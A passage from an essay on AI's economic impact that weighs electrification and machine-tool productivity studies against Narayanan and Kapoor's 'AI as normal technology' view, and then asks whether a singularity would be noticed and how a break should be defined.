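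Smith cites a study of electrification as evidence. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared US industries that needed a lot of power with those that needed little, between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage. By 1900, labour productivity in the industries that needed more power, relative to the others, had risen 4% more near the plants than elsewhere. The difference reached about 11% by 1920 and then stayed there. When the researchers compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, they found no clear gain until 1930.

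The timing fits Smith's account well, since the gains came early where power was cheap and were complete within a few decades. Their size fits less well, since an extra 11% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, though this figure is a difference between industries and the total gain from electricity may have been larger. The change was more abrupt for some workers. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected factories employed a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of low-skilled production workers.

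His other source, on computerised machine tools, is *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?* (2005), in which Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw studied American valve factories. At one plant, a typical product required seven machines in 1980 and only two in 2002. The newer machines saved the most time on setup for each new product, because there is a limit to how fast any machine can cut steel. Using five machines instead of six cut 56 minutes from a typical 495-minute setup.

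Factories that bought these machines also moved from long runs of standard valves towards small custom orders, and a threshold in setup time can explain the shift. A 500-minute setup adds 50 minutes of work per valve in a batch of 10, but only one minute per valve in a batch of 500. If customers will pay enough extra for a custom valve to cover 20 more minutes of work, small batches become more profitable once setup takes less than about 204 minutes. But the change from seven machines to two took 22 years, so the study is better evidence that gradual improvement can change what a company sells than that productivity rises in a burst.

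### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect adoption to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply small effects. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and spreading those products through society, each of which happens at its own speed. Where mistakes are dangerous, use can lag decades behind ability because organisations and regulations change slowly. They also consider benchmarks a poor guide to economic effects, because benchmarks measure progress in methods. In a May 2025 post, they denied that any threshold of capability would lead to sudden impacts.

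This conflicts less with Smith's view than it seems to, because they reject a single large threshold and he describes many small ones. Electrification fits both accounts, since it was quick near the dams but slow in the country as a whole. They disagree more about how long the lag will be. Economists have usually attributed the slow gains from electricity to the need to reorganise factories. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable power, because factories with access to cheap power reorganised quickly. If AI is similar, ordinary companies could adopt it much faster than factories adopted electric motors, since anyone with an internet connection can already use it. The finding applies less to hospitals and courts, which can't decide alone how to use AI.

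In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi similarly criticized writers who treat human institutions as waste that advanced AI will eliminate. In a September 2025 guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had come to share their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that one product shouldn't change anyone's mind about the long run. By the same standard, one spectacular proof shouldn't change anyone's mind either.

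At a conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", and explained why recursive self-improvement didn't worry him. The qualification is important because slow adoption, though a reason to expect a long delay between ability and use, can't show that ability itself will keep rising at its old pace.

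Critics' replies vary in strength. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it is irrelevant to how fast companies adopt AI.

A better reply starts from an observation that seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI can't yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, "not even translator". If each job consists of 20 tasks and AI can do a random 90% of all tasks, it can do every task in only 12% of jobs. At 99% of tasks, it can do 82% of jobs completely. We should therefore expect few fully automated jobs whether AI is decades or only a few years from replacing people.

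AI might also need less reorganisation than earlier technologies. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but a system that could learn a job the way a new employee does would fit into the company as it is. Current systems can't do this. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Removing this limitation could push many tasks over their thresholds at once.

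### An explosion that spreads slowly

Suppose that AI research runs at ten times its current speed for a year, while companies and governments adopt the results as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. By the end of it, the leading laboratories have systems they had expected nine years later. Earlier trends are then useless to AI researchers, and also to people who defend computer networks, because attackers don't need a regulator's approval and can use a new ability the day it becomes available. Nurses, builders and finance ministers could still rely on the old trends for years.

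How long they could do so depends on how much there is to adopt. American factories used almost no electricity in 1890, but by 1930 it supplied 80% of their power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). If the results of the research explosion also took forty years to spread and eventually doubled world output, they would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. That would be a remarkable boom, but many countries have experienced similar ones. If the results raised output tenfold over the same period, they would add about 6 points a year. Slow adoption therefore preserves the old trends only if the total change is fairly small. Any country that adopted the results faster could also pull far ahead of the others.

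In this case, AI progress accelerates enormously, but most people's expectations hold up for years. Many people's expectations fail over ten years of steady progress, even though nothing accelerates. So whether research accelerates is a poor guide to when any particular group will experience the break.

### Whether anyone has to notice

Bostrom says people might miss the singularity just as a traveller falling into a black hole can "glide over the hole's event horizon" without noticing. The comparison works for very large black holes, since a small one would tear the traveller apart before they reached the horizon. No instrument on board can detect the horizon, because its position depends on later events as well as present conditions.

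The event horizon comparison is about losing the ability to turn back, which could happen at any speed. Sam Altman claimed in 2025 that we were already past the event horizon, and Fortune (2025) allowed that he might be right. But nobody can check this claim unless he says which decisions are no longer open to us. Marcus says one is still open, because people can switch the machines off. A traveller who had crossed a black hole's event horizon might feel just as free to turn back, but people on Earth could at least try switching the machines off.

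A break in the pace of change must eventually become visible as forecasts start to fail, but this can take a long time. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. Every point on an exponential curve looks like a turning point, so feeling that we are at one is not evidence that we are. Whether a break is visible even in hindsight depends on what is measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the Industrial Revolution is hard to spot on a chart of British output, which looks like one smooth curve. It also describes the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects economic output to give some warning. He thinks output will double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

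### Definitions that fit any large change

In July, Smith wrote that superintelligence, or whatever one calls it, "is certainly here", yet "the world remains much the same". Clifford Sosin, whom he quotes, agrees that it has arrived and calls it "incremental". If superintelligence can be incremental and electricity can be normal, we learn little from such labels about how much will change. We also learn nothing specific about AI from a definition of the singularity that the arrival of electricity would satisfy. Seth, by contrast, requires a singularity to "be good at everything and change everything", a standard that perhaps nothing will ever meet.

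Calling something a qualitative break is informative only if we know which trend should fail, for whom and by when. For example, a test that counts a doubling of output within ten years as a break sets a high bar, since world output would grow by about 44% in that time at its average rate since 2000. It would miss the Industrial Revolution, the best-known break in economic history, because British output never doubled in a decade during that period. A test over a century would detect it, but too late to help anyone prepare. Smith's forecast that AI will surpass people in most fields within a few years is specific enough to be proved wrong. His claim that this would matter as much as an explosion is harder to test, because he doesn't say which economic or political trends it would end.
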